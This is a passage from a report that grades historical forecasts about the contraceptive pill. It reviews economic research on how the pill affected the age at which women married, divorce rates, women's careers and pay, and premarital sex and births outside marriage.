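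Forecasters missed a large rise in the age at which women married. Almost half of female college graduates born in 1950 married before age 23, about the same share as among those born in the 1940s. Fewer than 30 percent of those born in 1957 did. Women's median age at first marriage is now about eight years higher than in 1960, according to the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank.

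Divorce changed just as much, with the annual rate rising from 9 per 1,000 married women to 23 over the 1960s and 1970s. Ignoring deaths, about 17 percent of marriages would end in divorce within 20 years at the lower rate, and about 37 percent at the higher rate. Stevenson and Wolfers (2007) wrote in *Marriage and Divorce* that the rate had since been falling for a quarter of a century.

### Why the pill might delay marriage

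Goldin and Katz explain the delay with a model in which equal numbers of men and women can marry either now or later. A man brings an income, *Y*, to the marriage, and a woman brings what they call nurturing, *N*. A woman who waits can also invest in a career, which is worth *a* to both partners. But each of them loses λ by waiting, the "impatience factor", which covers abstinence and the lost benefits of a shared home.

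| | Marry now | Marry later |
|---|---|---|
| Husband gets | *N* | *N* + *a* − λ |
| Wife gets | *Y* | *Y* + *a* − λ |

Both partners gain from waiting if *a* is greater than λ. The pill lowers λ by letting unmarried couples have sex with little risk of pregnancy, so waiting becomes worthwhile for more women.

The pill also affects who marries whom. In the model, everyone agrees who the best partners are, so the man with the highest income marries the woman with the most to offer, and so on down the list. As a made-up example, suppose there are three women and the pill lowers λ from 5 to 2.

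| | *N* | *a* | Value to a husband before the pill | Value to a husband after the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 8 (marries later) | 11 (marries later) |
| Beth | 5 | 4 | 5 (marries now) | 7 (marries later) |
| Carol | 6 | 1 | 6 (marries now) | 6 (marries now) |

Ann would have had a career anyway, but she now gives up less by waiting. Beth now chooses a career and overtakes Carol, who has to marry the poorest of the three men instead of the middle one. Carol is worse off even though nothing about her has changed. In the model, all men gain from the pill and women gain on average, but women with poor career prospects can lose.

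The pill also affects marriage indirectly. Katz explained in Harvard Magazine's *Prosperity and the Pill* (2001) that before the pill, a woman who stayed celibate while she started a career might then face "a very thin marriage market". If other people also delay marriage, she has more men to choose from. Goldin and Katz call this a "social multiplier", because each couple that waits makes waiting more attractive to others, including women who have no career plans or don't take the pill. People who marry later may also choose better, since they know more about what they want.

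The model makes no clear prediction about divorce. Better matches should reduce it, but a wife with a good career can more easily afford to leave, and couples with fewer children may have less reason to stay together.

### The estimates for age at marriage

Goldin and Katz tested the model on 1980 census records of 60,714 female college graduates born from 1935 to 1957. They compared women whose state of birth, when they were 18, let minors get the pill without a parent's consent with women whose state of birth did not. Abortion laws were changing too, so they tried several ways of adjusting for abortion. Of these women, 41 percent had married before age 23. The table gives the estimated effects on that share.

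| What the comparison allows for | Effect of pill access | Effect of abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Pill law only | −2.0 points | Not included |
| Whether abortion was legal | −1.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Whether abortion was legal, and separate state trends | −2.1 points | −1.1 points |
| State abortion rate | −1.0 points | −2.6 points |
| State abortion rate, and separate state trends | −2.3 points | +0.2 points |

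(In the last two rows, the abortion effect is for a rise from no legal abortions to 0.4 per live birth, roughly the change between women born in the 1940s and those born in 1957.)

The pill's estimated effect is about 2 points in most of these versions, while the estimated effect of abortion varies a lot. The abortion rate seems to matter more than access to the pill when the model omits separate state trends, but its effect disappears when the model includes them. The versions with trends, which favor the pill, are preferable if early marriage was already declining at different speeds in different states.

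Even these pill estimates are not very precise. Goldin and Katz calculate the margin of error in two ways. Under the more cautious method, the 2.0-point effect in the first row falls just short of statistical significance, though the two estimates with state trends are significant. The effect was 3.2 points for women who could get the pill by 17 and 1.3 points for those who could first get it between 18 and 20. This makes sense if girls with earlier access had more time to change their plans.

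The share of graduates who married before 23 fell by 8.7 points, from 47.0 percent of those born in the 1940s to 38.3 percent of those born from 1950 to 1954. In a state where all the younger women had early access to the pill, effects of 2.1 to 3.2 points would account for 24 to 37 percent of that fall. Early access must explain a smaller share of the national change, because most women born in the early 1950s turned 18 before their state had an early access law. The estimate leaves out any effect the pill had in every state at once, so the pill's full contribution could be larger.

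### Careers and later marital status

For careers, Goldin and Katz compared birth cohorts nationwide, using the 1970, 1980 and 1990 censuses to follow college graduates born from 1921 to 1960 through their thirties and forties. They used two measures of a cohort's access to the pill. The share who took it before age 21 rose from zero to 35 percent, and the share born in states with early legal access rose from zero to 98 percent. The table shows the change that each rise would produce.

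| Outcome at ages 30 to 49 | From the rise in pill use | From the rise in legal access |
|---|---|---|
| In a profession other than nursing or schoolteaching | +1.7 points | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Doctor, dentist, vet, lawyer or judge | +1.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Never married | Not given | +6.0 points |
| Divorced, among women who had ever married | −1.1 points (not significant) | −5.5 points |

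The share of women graduates in medicine and law rose by only 1.7 points from 1970 to 1990, so on these figures the pill could account for most of the rise, though that probably overstates its effect. Feminism and the laws against sex discrimination reached the same cohorts at about the same time, and a comparison of cohorts can't easily separate their effects from the pill's.

The estimate for divorce is also doubtful. Only about 10 percent of women who had ever married were divorced at the census, so a reduction of 5.5 points would be very large. The estimated reduction falls to about 1 point when the measure is actual use of the pill, and the abortion rate becomes the main influence. The census figure also leaves out women who had divorced and remarried.

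### Other explanations for later marriage

Goldin and Katz considered several rival explanations. It is unlikely, for example, that feminist states changed their laws first and would have seen later marriage anyway, because the earliest states to give minors access included Georgia, Mississippi, Arkansas and Tennessee as well as California and New York.

Antidiscrimination law came slightly too late to have started the change, because women's applications to professional schools had already begun to climb around 1970. The federal agency responsible for the 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work did little to enforce it until the early 1970s. Title IX, which gave women equal access to federally funded colleges, passed in 1972 but had no guidelines until 1975. Better job prospects also wouldn't explain why more single women were having sex.

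A shortage of slightly older men, another possible cause of later marriage, does not fit the timing. Women usually married men two or three years their senior, and the first baby-boom women, born in the mid to late 1940s, outnumbered such men but still married young. The sharp delay came among women born after 1950, who had better odds of finding a husband.

Goldin and Katz found feminism the hardest explanation to assess, and it is still a serious one. In 1963, 80 percent of non-Catholic women in college wanted at least three children, and by 1973 only 29 percent did. The pill made small families and long careers easier to achieve, but it doesn't fully explain why so many women came to want them. Another reason for caution about the pill's role is that Japanese women also began to marry later in the early 1970s, when it was still illegal there.

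### Pill or abortion?

Myers found that legal abortion, not the pill, delayed marriage, and that the pill's effect on college graduates disappeared once she corrected the dates of the state laws. *The Effect of Increased Access to IVF on Women's Careers* (2022) reports that, in her published version, legal access to abortion reduced marriage before 19 by 19 percent.

*Power of the Spillover*, a draft paper by Fletcher and Venator, examined whether access to the pill and abortion also affected men's marriages. It used census data on men born from 1934 to 1982 and Myers's later list of laws. Men were 15 percent less likely to marry by 20, and 9 percent less likely to marry by 25, if women their age could get a legal abortion at 18. By 30 these men were slightly more likely to have married, so they were postponing marriage rather than giving it up. Access to the pill had no significant effect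 on when men married, though it narrowed the age gap between husbands and wives by a little over a month.

This supports Myers, but it uses her dates, so it isn't independent of her work. The draft's percentages also look unreliable. It gives 18.3 percent as the share of men without access who had married by 25, yet in 1960 half of American men who married did so before 23.

Goldin and Katz's best reply is that the pill was far more common than abortion. Among sexually active college women aged 18 and 19 in 1971, 42 percent had taken the pill and 5 percent had ever had an abortion. But these figures don't show which did more to delay marriage. An unplanned pregnancy often led straight to a wedding, so one abortion could prevent an early marriage that was otherwise almost certain, whereas a woman who took the pill might not have become pregnant without it.

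A better test would repeat Goldin and Katz's analysis with agreed dates for when each state gave early access to the pill, and with the newer methods of comparing states. It would also focus on women who turned 21 before states began to legalize abortion in 1970, as Bailey did when studying births. If early access delayed marriage even among these women, Goldin and Katz would have a strong case. But few states gave early access soon enough to affect them.

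Current evidence suggests that abortion influenced very early marriage more than the pill did. This is less clear for college graduates, who usually married later and had more to gain from planning ahead. But neither the pill nor abortion explains most of the decline in early marriage. The share of female graduates who married before 23 fell by about 20 percentage points between the 1950 and 1957 birth cohorts, several times any effect that Goldin and Katz found.

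### Marrying to get the pill

The pill may have encouraged some women to marry earlier. When most single women could not yet get it, a young woman could gain access by marrying. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many states lowered the minimum age for marriage without parental consent from 21 to 18. *How the other half lived* (Edlund and Machado, 2015) uses these changes to study what happened when women could marry sooner.

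Women married earlier where the law allowed it, but had children later within marriage. They also got more education and better jobs, and the gains were largest among women who did not go to college. An earlier version of *How the other half lived* argues, against Goldin and Katz, that early marriage need not have stopped a woman from having a career if wives could get the pill from 1960 onward.

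This fits Myers's odd finding that women were more likely to marry before 20 where the pill was legal but minors needed a parent's consent. But a lower marriage age would bring some weddings forward anyway, so this doesn't prove that women married to get the pill. The delay in having children is better evidence that young wives were using contraception to plan their lives. Someone who predicted in 1960 that women would marry earlier might therefore have been right about some women for a few years, even though the national trend soon turned toward later marriage.

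### Did the pill cause more divorces?

Several changes besides the pill could have raised the divorce rate. Stevenson and Wolfers point to changes in wages and in divorce law. Many states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement.

Studies disagree about the pill's own effect on divorce. The economist Robert Michael compared yearly national divorce rates from 1920 to 1974 with the spread of the pill and the IUD. According to Goldin and Katz, he found that the new contraceptives helped explain why divorce rose faster in the 1960s. This is weak evidence because many other things were changing in those years.

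*Divorce and the birth control pill* (Marcén, 2012) used a better design, comparing states that had Comstock-era bans on contraceptive sales with states that did not, as Bailey's research on births did. Using divorce rates from 1950 to 1985, Marcén found that the bans reduced divorce, which implies that access to the pill increased it. The result held after allowing for women's employment and for early legal access. Marcén argues that the pill had this effect because control over childbearing made wives more independent. The main limitation is that the bans lost much of their force after 1965, before most of the rise in divorce.

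Goldin and Katz, by contrast, found that women with early access to the pill were less likely to be divorced. Myers also cites a 2012 study by Zuppann that linked early access to more stable marriages.

These results may be compatible because they concern different women. The sales bans mainly affected wives, many of whom had married before they could get the pill. Some may have used their new independence to leave bad marriages. Early legal access affected single women, who could take more time to choose a husband. The pill could therefore have increased divorce among couples who were already married and reduced it among couples who married later. Divorce rose in the 1960s and 1970s and declined afterward, which is consistent with this explanation but also with several others.

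The promoters' forecast was mostly about married couples, so Marcén's study is the closer test of it, and the results count against the forecast. The effect on single women may have been what the promoters hoped for, but it came from better choices of partner, not from relieving married couples of fear.

### Living together and choosing partners

Christensen's *The pill and partnerships* (2012) used differences in early legal access to the pill to study cohabitation. The pill increased cohabitation, mostly as a step in choosing a spouse rather than as a replacement for marriage. This supports the idea that the pill gave couples more time to find out whether they suited each other.

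The pill's benefits were probably unequal. *The Paradox of the Pill* (Beauchamp and Pakaluk, 2014) tested Goldin and Katz's prediction that some women would lose out in the marriage market. It used a national survey from 1987 and 1988 to compare the earnings of women's partners before and after states gave minors access to the pill. With access, women from more educated families had partners who earned more, while women from less educated families had partners who earned less, by nearly the same amount.

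That is what happens to Beth and Carol in the example above. However, the study uses Bailey's original dates for the state laws. Many of those dates later turned out to be wrong, so the result needs to be checked using the corrected ones. None of the forecasts of happier marriages took into account that the pill might help some women marry well at the expense of others.

### Grades

Divorce figures can't show whether the pill made marriages happier. A couple may be glad of the pill and still divorce for other reasons, and divorces can rise simply because unhappy people find it easier to leave. Kistner's warning partly described husbands he already knew of, and no figures show whether more men became impotent because their wives took the pill.

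The forecast of fewer divorces is easier to grade, and it was a bold one, since the divorce rate was roughly flat in 1960.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and others: happier marriages | Can't be graded from divorce figures | None given | Undecided |
| Promoters: fewer divorces | Wrong | Wrong; the rate more than doubled | Probably wrong for couples already married; possibly fewer divorces among later marriages, but for another reason |
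| Kistner: some husbands threatened or impotent | Can't be graded | None given | Undecided |
| Spencer: enormous impact on marriage | None given | Marriage changed enormously, but the pill's measured effects are modest or disputed | None given |
| Earlier or later marriage | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |

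## Forecasts about women's education, work and pay

Later marriage gave young women more time to study and start careers. Some economists now count this among the pill's main effects, but forecasters in the 1960s gave it little attention. According to Reason, May found that the men who developed and promoted the pill were so absorbed in world affairs that they overlooked the change in women's lives.

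### What feminists expected

Margaret Sanger had argued since at least 1920 that no woman was free until she could choose whether to become a mother. She and McCormick wanted the pill to give women that choice. This was more a hope than a forecast, since it left open what women would do with their freedom. It also concerned mainly wives, whereas economists later looked for effects on single women, such as whether they went to law school.

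*More Power to the Pill* (Bailey, 2006) opens with H. G. Wells's 1931 prediction that in a hundred years Sanger's movement would be "the most influential of all time". The hundred years end in 2031, but there is no agreed way to measure a movement's influence.

Gloria Steinem came closer to a forecast that can be graded. In *A Revolution from Within*, a Magazeum interview, she recalls that Esquire wanted someone to write about the pill when it was new. In her article, published in 1962, she worried that women's roles would change faster than men's attitudes toward them, though she didn't say when or by how much.

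Writers often quote Clare Boothe Luce, a playwright and former congresswoman, as saying that modern woman was at last free to pursue a career. The remark describes a freedom women already had, so it isn't a forecast.

Some feminists opposed the pill. In *The Doctors' Case Against the Pill* (1969), the journalist Barbara Seaman argued that it was dangerous and that doctors were not warning women. She was right that it could cause blood clots, and manufacturers later cut the doses. By 2001 the pill contained a tenth to a twentieth as much progestin, a synthetic hormone, as Enovid had (Goldin and Katz, *On The Pill*, 2001). But her case was about health and has little bearing on careers.

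### What officials and clergy talked about

Officials who supported birth control usually talked about population and economic growth. In June 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told the United Nations that less than $5 spent on population control was worth $100 invested in economic growth, The Saturday Evening Post reported. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, approved the pill for single women because of overpopulation, not to promote women's independence.

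Beauchamp (2020), in *Humanae Vitae at Fifty Years and the Economics of the Pill*, points out that Paul VI welcomed "a new understanding of the dignity of woman and her place in society" in the encyclical. But he described this as a change already under way, and did not predict that contraception would speed it up.

Kingsley Davis reasoned in the opposite direction, seeing equal pay and education for women as a way to reduce births.

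As with age at marriage, forecasters may have missed the question because they were thinking of married women. A wife of 30 in 1960 had usually finished her education, so they would have expected the pill to change the size of her family more than her choice of profession.

### What young women expected for themselves

Young women's plans for their own working lives provide a numerical forecast. Beauchamp, citing a 2006 lecture by Claudia Goldin, reports that 30 percent of young women in 1968 expected to be working at 35, compared with 85 percent in 1985. Such answers mix predictions with wishes, but they can be checked.

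Women who were 14 to 24 in 1968 turned 35 between 1979 and 1989. In Bailey's data for all women born from 1935 to 1960, 64 percent were in the labor force at ages 31 to 35 and 71 percent at 36 to 40. *The Opt-In Revolution?* (Bailey, Hershbein and Miller 2012) reports that about 55 percent of women born in the mid-1940s were in the labor force at 30, as were 69 percent of those born in the early 1950s. So around two-thirds of the young women of 1968 were probably working or looking for work at 35, more than twice as many as had expected to be.

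The young women of 1968 could have made a better forecast by looking at women ten years older. Of women born in the mid-1930s, 39 percent were in the labor force at 30, around 1965. The young women expected to work less than these older women already did, even though women's employment was rising.

Goldin and Katz think that young women in the late 1960s still hoped to live as their mothers had. Within a few years they had changed their minds. Goldin attributes the change partly to the older women they saw going out to work, and also to feminism, the pill and rising divorce, which made it riskier to depend on a husband's income.

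The 1985 forecast was much better. About three-quarters of American women in their late thirties were in the labor force in the 1990s. The young women surveyed in 1985 had therefore overestimated the share who would work by roughly 10 percentage points, whereas those surveyed in 1968 had underestimated it by about 35.

Extending the 1955–1960 trend would also have produced a good forecast. It would have put the share of wives in the labor force at 45.5 percent in 1980, when the actual share was about 50 percent.

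### The professions and the pay gap

The change in the professions was much more sudden, and nobody could have predicted it by extending a trend. Goldin and Katz give women's share of first-year students in four kinds of professional school.

| Professional school | Until about 1970 | About 1980 | Early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4% | More than a third | More than 40% |
| Medicine | Under 10% | About a third | More than 40% |
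| Business (MBA) | 3% | About a third | More than 35% |
| Dentistry | 1% | About a fifth | More than 35% |

The professions themselves changed more slowly, because most people in them had trained years earlier. Women were still 27 percent of physicians and 29 percent of lawyers and judges in 1999. Someone who checked a forecast about women's careers as early as 1980 would have missed most of the effect.

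Women's pay also rose late relative to men's. From the 1960s to 1979, women who worked full time all year earned about 60 percent as much as men. By 1989 they earned 69 percent as much. One would expect this delay if young women spent the 1970s in school and in junior jobs, and earned more as a result in the 1980s.

Women also stopped leaving work when they had children. Those born before 1940 tended to drop out of the labor force in their twenties and return when their children were older. Bailey found no such dip in participation among women born in 1955. Compared with women born in 1940, their participation rate was 24 percentage points higher at age 25 and 20 points higher at age 30.

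### How better timing could change a career

Having fewer children explains little of the rise in women's employment. Bailey cites an estimate by the economists Joshua Angrist and William Evans that the decline in third and later children accounted for about 2 of the 16.8 percentage points by which women's employment rose between 1970 and 1990. She argues that the pill mattered more for letting women choose when to have children than for reducing how many they had.

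A made-up example shows why timing matters. Suppose a three-year law degree costs a woman $40,000 in fees and lost wages, and a finished degree is worth $50,000 to her. If she becomes pregnant she will have to leave, and an unfinished degree is worth nothing. With condoms, at the typical failure rate of 12 percent a year, she has a 68 percent chance of finishing, so enrolling is worth about $34,000 on average, less than it costs. With the pill, at 3 percent a year, her chance rises to 91 percent and the average value to about $45,600, which gives her good reason to enroll.

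The pill can therefore change the plans of a woman who would never have become pregnant without it, since she can't know that at 18. It can also change how other people treat her. Goldin and Katz suggest that professors and employers took young women more seriously once they expected the women to stay.

Goldin and Katz argue that even Japan, where fertility fell and women married later without the pill, may support their case, because women's lives there otherwise changed very little. This is weak evidence, since Japanese employers and families also differed from American ones in many ways.

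### More work in the late twenties

Bailey tested the idea using differences between states in early legal access to the pill and more than 700,000 observations of women in the Current Population Survey from 1964 to 2001.

Women with early access to the pill were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in the labor force at ages 26 to 30, and about 2 points more likely at 31 to 35. There was no clear difference after 35, or at 21 to 25, when more of them may have been in school. By 35, they had worked at least 650 more hours on average, or about four months of full-time work.

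Bailey also checked whether the states that changed their laws early were already unusual. Neither women's wages and education in 1960 nor the spread of washing machines and freezers predicted when a state would change its law. Only the share of Catholics did, and states with a larger share changed their laws later.

Bailey calculated that early access to the pill explains about 3 of the 20 percentage points by which labor force participation rose among women aged 16 to 30 between 1970 and 1990. IWPR reports this as 15 percent of the increase without mentioning the age limit, and Bailey advised caution about the figure. Like other estimates of early access, hers could understate the pill's full effect. But she also thought the pill might have mattered very little without rising wages, new office jobs and laws against discrimination.

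The evidence about how early access to the pill led women to work more is weaker than it first appeared. In 2006 Bailey reported that early access reduced the share of mothers who had their first child before age 22 by 7 to 9 percentage points. She later lost her computer code and could not reproduce the result. Bailey (2009) explains in *Erratum and Addendum* that a combination of errors had given one group of women 100 times too much weight. The corrected reduction was 0.9 to 1.5 points.

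Bailey did not revise her estimates for work, but the correction makes them harder to explain. If early access led 4 more women in every 100 to work in their late twenties, but only 1 or 2 more to put off a first birth past 21, most of the additional workers can't be women who avoided early motherhood. The gap in first births had also almost closed by 23, which makes delayed motherhood an even less likely explanation for work in the late twenties.

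The pill may have changed women's plans more than it changed when they had children. When Bailey compared women with the same education and type of job, the effect on labor-force participation disappeared, which suggests that early access to the pill led women to train for different careers. But women's employment may also have been rising in the states with early access for some other reason.

### Lower pay at first, higher pay later

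Bailey and colleagues used a survey that began in 1968 with 5,159 women aged 14 to 24 and followed them for decades. It recorded where each woman was living at 21, so the researchers could tell more accurately who had had early access to the pill. They used the corrected list of state laws that Bailey had helped to compile.

At ages 20 to 24, working women with early access to the pill earned 3 percent less per hour than other women. By their early forties they earned 5 percent more, and by their late forties 8 percent more. Their lower pay at first may reflect time spent investing in their skills, since they were also more likely to be in college in their early twenties and to report job training in their late twenties.

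Nearly two-thirds of the 8 percent came from longer work experience. More education and better occupations each accounted for about a sixth. By their late twenties, women with early access had worked fewer hours than other women, but by their early forties they had worked about 2,300 hours more, a little over a year of full-time work.

Bailey and colleagues estimate that the pill accounts for 10 percent of the narrowing of the pay gap between men and women in the 1980s and 30 percent in the 1990s. If the 10 percent applies to full-time annual earnings, the pill accounts for about 1 of the 9 percentage points by which the gap narrowed in the 1980s. The share is larger in the 1990s partly because women who had early access to the pill had by then reached the ages at which their pay advantage over women without early access was greatest.

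The researchers compared 18 facts about the women's childhoods, such as their parents' education and whether the family had magazines at home. Only one differed noticeably between women with and without early access, and about two would be expected to differ by chance. They also used a separate survey to confirm that the laws affected use of the pill. Women with early access were 16 percentage points more likely to have taken it before 21, and the difference shrank once women could get it anyway. This second check relies on only five states and on women who had married by 1970.

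### Who gained

The benefits went mostly to women who had done reasonably well in school. Bailey and colleagues divided the women into thirds by their scores on high school aptitude tests.

| Test scores | Hourly pay, ages 30 to 49 | Schooling by age 40 | Work experience by the early forties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Middle third | About 20% higher | About half a year more | 3,500 more hours |
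| Highest third | Small gain, mostly not significant | About half a year more | 2,800 more hours |

Part of the 20 percent gain comes from more women working rather than higher pay, because these figures count women without a job as earning nothing. The groups are also small, with roughly 1,000 women in each third, spread across the country, because test scores were available for only two-thirds of the women.

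Women in the top third may have gained less in pay because the most able women were already finding ways into good careers. Women in the lowest third may have lost pay. They earned about 15 percent less in their early thirties, but that result did not hold when the researchers allowed for separate trends in each state. Women in this group were also more likely to be divorced by their late twenties.

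Women who did not go to college gained little or nothing in pay. Brookings' *Three Facts about Birth Control and Social Mobility* suggests this may be because better contraception does little for women whose opportunities are so limited that an early birth hardly worsens their prospects.

But the largest gains in schooling went to women from the poorest third of families, who completed about half a year more if they had early access to the pill. The share of them enrolled in college in their early twenties rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. A capable girl from a poor family may have had the most to gain, because her parents were less able to support her and a baby while she finished a degree.

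### The effect on college is doubtful

Bailey and colleagues found that early access to the pill raised college enrollment among women aged 20 to 24 by 4.9 percentage points. Their estimate was 2.6 points when they assigned each woman to the state where she went to high school, and 6.6 points when they allowed for the Vietnam War. In an earlier working paper, the economist Heinrich Hock found an increase of about 2.5 points at ages 21 and 22.

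Later work casts doubt on whether early access led more women to finish college. Using Myers's dates, Lindo and colleagues found a smaller, statistically insignificant effect on years of education, and Deneault found that the effect on bachelor's degrees disappeared with newer statistical methods. IWPR was therefore much too confident in stating that contraceptive access had enabled over 250,000 women to get bachelor's degrees by 2000.

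Deneault also looked at what women studied. If the pill encouraged women to aim for men's careers, more of them should have majored in subjects such as engineering, economics and finance, in which men had earned at least 70 percent of the degrees. Women moved into these fields after many states changed their laws, but the trend for men shifted at about the same time. Most of the tests found no clear effect of the pill.

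This is only indirect evidence about the professions, because a woman can enter law school with a degree in English. Deneault's surveys also date from 2009 to 2019, when the women were in their fifties or older. Educated women tend to live longer, so the surveys may overrepresent them.

### Did the gains last until retirement?

Lindo and colleagues used Social Security records to follow the working lives of 7,608 women. Using Myers's dates, they found that women with early access were 5.5 percentage points more likely to have a job covered by Social Security at ages 25 to 29, and 5.4 points more likely at 30 to 34. This supports Bailey's finding that women with early access worked more at those ages. But some of the women may just have moved from uncovered jobs to covered ones, since only 62 percent of public employees were covered in 1981.

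The records show no clear difference in covered work from ages 35 to 49. They also contain little information about pay because they omit earnings from uncovered jobs. To study pay in later life, Lindo and colleagues used interviews conducted when the women were in their fifties.

With Bailey's revised dates, women with early access earned about 2 percent more per hour at ages 50 to 54, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so an advantage like the 8 percent that Bailey and colleagues found for women in their late forties is still possible. At 55 and older, women with early access earned about 3 percent less, with a margin of about 7 points, so an 8 percent advantage is unlikely at those ages. Using Myers's dates leads to the same conclusion for the older group.

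The advantage may have faded as the most successful women retired. Bailey and colleagues saw signs of this among professional women even in their forties. The 8 percent estimate may also have been too high.

### How much depends on the dates

The dispute over state laws affects some of these findings more than others. Bailey's 2006 article used her original dates, many of which were wrong, but the Social Security records support her main result when Myers's dates are used instead. The finding that women worked more in their late twenties and early thirties is therefore the most reliable of the group.

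The pay estimates are less secure. They are based on the revised dates, which still differ from Myers's in some states. Bailey and colleagues' results hardly changed when they accounted for whether abortion was legal in a woman's state and how far she would have had to travel for one. But they did not account for whether she could consent to an abortion without her parents, which Myers criticized earlier studies for omitting.

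These studies of work and pay also did not use the newer methods that removed the estimated effect on college degrees. Applying those methods to work and pay would be more useful than another study using the old ones.

On current evidence, early access to the pill probably helped women build longer careers and may have raised their pay in middle age. These effects were modest compared with the overall change in women's working lives.

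### Grades

This report grades Sanger and McCormick's hope as a forecast that the pill would give wives more control over childbearing and, with it, more freedom in the rest of their lives. The young women made forecasts about their own lives and did not say what would cause the outcomes they expected.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanger and McCormick: more control and freedom for wives | Right | None given | Right about births; plausible for work |
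| Wells: Sanger's movement the most influential ever by 2031 | Can't be graded | Can't be graded | None given |
| Steinem: women's roles change faster than men's attitudes | Right about women's roles; men's attitudes are hard to measure | None given | Undecided |
| Young women in 1968: 30 percent working at 35 | Wrong; implied less work than women already did | Wrong; about two-thirds were in the labor force | None given |
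| Young women in 1985: 85 percent working at 35 | Right | Somewhat too high | None given |
| Doctors, clergy and officials: women's careers | Rarely forecast | Rarely forecast | Rarely forecast |

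## Forecasts about sex and births outside marriage

Forecasters said much more about sex than about women's careers. Religious writers expected contraception to loosen sexual morals, and some doctors expected the pill to reduce births to unmarried women. Many of the students and college officials quoted in The Saturday Evening Post in 1966 doubted that the pill was changing much. "The change was there," one student said. "The pills just make it easier."

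Some of these forecasts are compatible, because the pill could encourage sex and still reduce births if it prevented more pregnancies than the additional sex caused. Sex before marriage did become more common, but births to unmarried women also rose, from about 5 percent of all births in 1960 to 18 percent in 1980 and about 40 percent by 2008.

### What the moralists expected

In a 1960 article for Christianity Today that didn't mention the pill, Sorokin forecast that sexual morals would keep getting looser as long as the existing culture was falling apart. If the world avoided another great war, he expected a more spiritual culture to force "sex anarchy" into retreat within a few decades.

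In paragraph 17 of *Humanae Vitae*, Paul VI warned that contraception might easily "open wide the way for marital infidelity" and lead to "a general lowering of moral standards". He reasoned that people, especially the young, are weak and need incentives to keep the moral law. He also feared that a man who got used to contraception "may forget the reverence due to a woman" and "reduce her to being a mere instrument for the satisfaction of his own desires".

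Paul VI did not mention births outside marriage, though his defenders now cite them as evidence that he was right. His warning covered all artificial contraception, including condoms, which men had been using for decades. If contraception made men respect women less, some of that effect should already have been visible in 1968.

Most members of Paul VI's commission disagreed with him. In one of the commission's secret papers, which the National Catholic Reporter published in April 1967, the majority denied that accepting contraception would encourage indulgence toward fornication or adultery, because their view of marriage ruled these out at least as strictly as the old one did. The minority, which included only four theologians, warned that the change would open the way to other sexual abuses. Fuchs, Sigmond and colleagues (1966) wrote in the majority's final report, *Pontifical Commission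 on Birth Control*, that couples who saw the new teaching as "an open door to laxism" would be making a grave mistake.

The majority's claim was mostly about what the Church could consistently teach, and only partly about how people would behave. It also depended on the Church accepting contraception, which it never did, so nobody can know how Catholics would have behaved if it had. Paul VI said he could not treat the commission's conclusions as final, because its members disagreed and some of their reasoning departed from the Church's constant teaching. Most American Catholics ignored the ban anyway. The historian Martin Marty writes in the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Fifty Years after Humanae Vitae* (2018) that 90 to 98 percent of Catholic couples admit to using forbidden methods.

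### What doctors and students expected

In their forecast, the doctors assumed that some single women would have sex whatever anyone told them. Spencer reported that some authorities hoped the pill would at least spare these women an unwanted child. Edward Tyler, who led an association of Planned Parenthood doctors, gave birth control at his Los Angeles clinic to girls who had already had a baby, or whose mothers feared they would soon become pregnant. Under such a rule, many girls would get birth control only after their first pregnancy.

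The students had a different reason for thinking the pill mattered little. One said women who already used other precautions were simply switching to a better one, as people had once switched from the horse and buggy to the automobile. John Munro, a Harvard dean, thought the real change was that young women had become more independent and spent much more time with men. One student who wasn't having sex took the pill anyway because she wanted to turn men down by choice and not out of fear.

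These students were probably right that sexual behavior was changing before most of them could get the pill. But it doesn't follow that the pill would have no further effect. If something gets easier, people usually do more of it. (Another student pointed out how much the automobile had done for sex.)

The most useful observation in Spencer's article came from Joseph Katz, a researcher at Stanford, who said that some couples rejected contraception because planning for sex seemed unromantic, or too serious a breach of their standards. He believed this was one of the biggest causes of unwanted pregnancy. *The Second Sexual Revolution*, part of Time's 1964 story on morals, made the same point. It also reported that births outside marriage had risen from 8.4 per thousand in 1940 to 16 in 1961 among teenagers, and from 11.2 to 41.2 among women in their early twenties. Yet by then shops, even supermarkets,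 were openly selling contraceptives. Someone who knew these figures had good reason to doubt that a better contraceptive alone would reduce such births.

### How sexual behavior changed

Sex before marriage was common before the pill. Lawrence Finer later found from national surveys that 82 percent of women who turned 15 between 1954 and 1963 had premarital sex by age 30. Among women who turned 15 in the next three decades, at least 91 percent did. Nevitt Sanford's much lower figures came from students at three colleges, who were young and probably more cautious than other women.

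The age at which women began having sex changed more. The table uses figures from Brookings' *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Births in the United States* (1996); the last row is calculated from its birth totals.

| | 1965–69 | 1970–74 | 1975–79 | 1980–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women with sexual experience at 16 | 14% | 23% | 28% | 33% |
| Black women with sexual experience at 16 | 35% | 42% | 51% | 50% |
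| Unmarried women on the pill at first intercourse | 6% | 15% | 13% | Not given |
| Births per 1,000 unmarried white women | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.7 | 18.9 |
| Births per 1,000 unmarried black women | 91.0 | 94.6 | 85.5 | 81.7 |
| Births outside marriage, share of all births | 9% | 12% | 16% | 20% |

The share of white women who were sexually experienced at 16 more than doubled in 15 years. Moy and Sanford saw no real change on campus in the mid-1960s, at the end of a calmer period. But about 85 percent of unmarried women in the 1970s were not on the pill when they first had sex, so the pill can't have directly protected most of them. Any large effect on when women started having sex must have been indirect, through changed customs or the knowledge that they could get the pill later.

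Infidelity is harder to track. Alfred Kinsey's studies, published in 1948 and 1953, suggested that about half of married men and a quarter of married women had an affair at some point, but he relied on volunteers. The General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample, has asked about infidelity since 1991. Usually about 20 percent of men and 13 percent of women who have ever married admit to it. The samples are too different to prove a decline, but there is no sign of the increase that Paul VI feared. Americans also became less tolerant of affairs for a time. The share who told the same survey that extramarital sex was always wrong rose from about 70 percent in 1973 to about 80 percent in 2000.

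### Why the share of births misleads

The share of births outside marriage is a poor test of the doctors' forecast, because it also depends on how many babies married women have. If they have fewer, the share rises even when single women behave as before.

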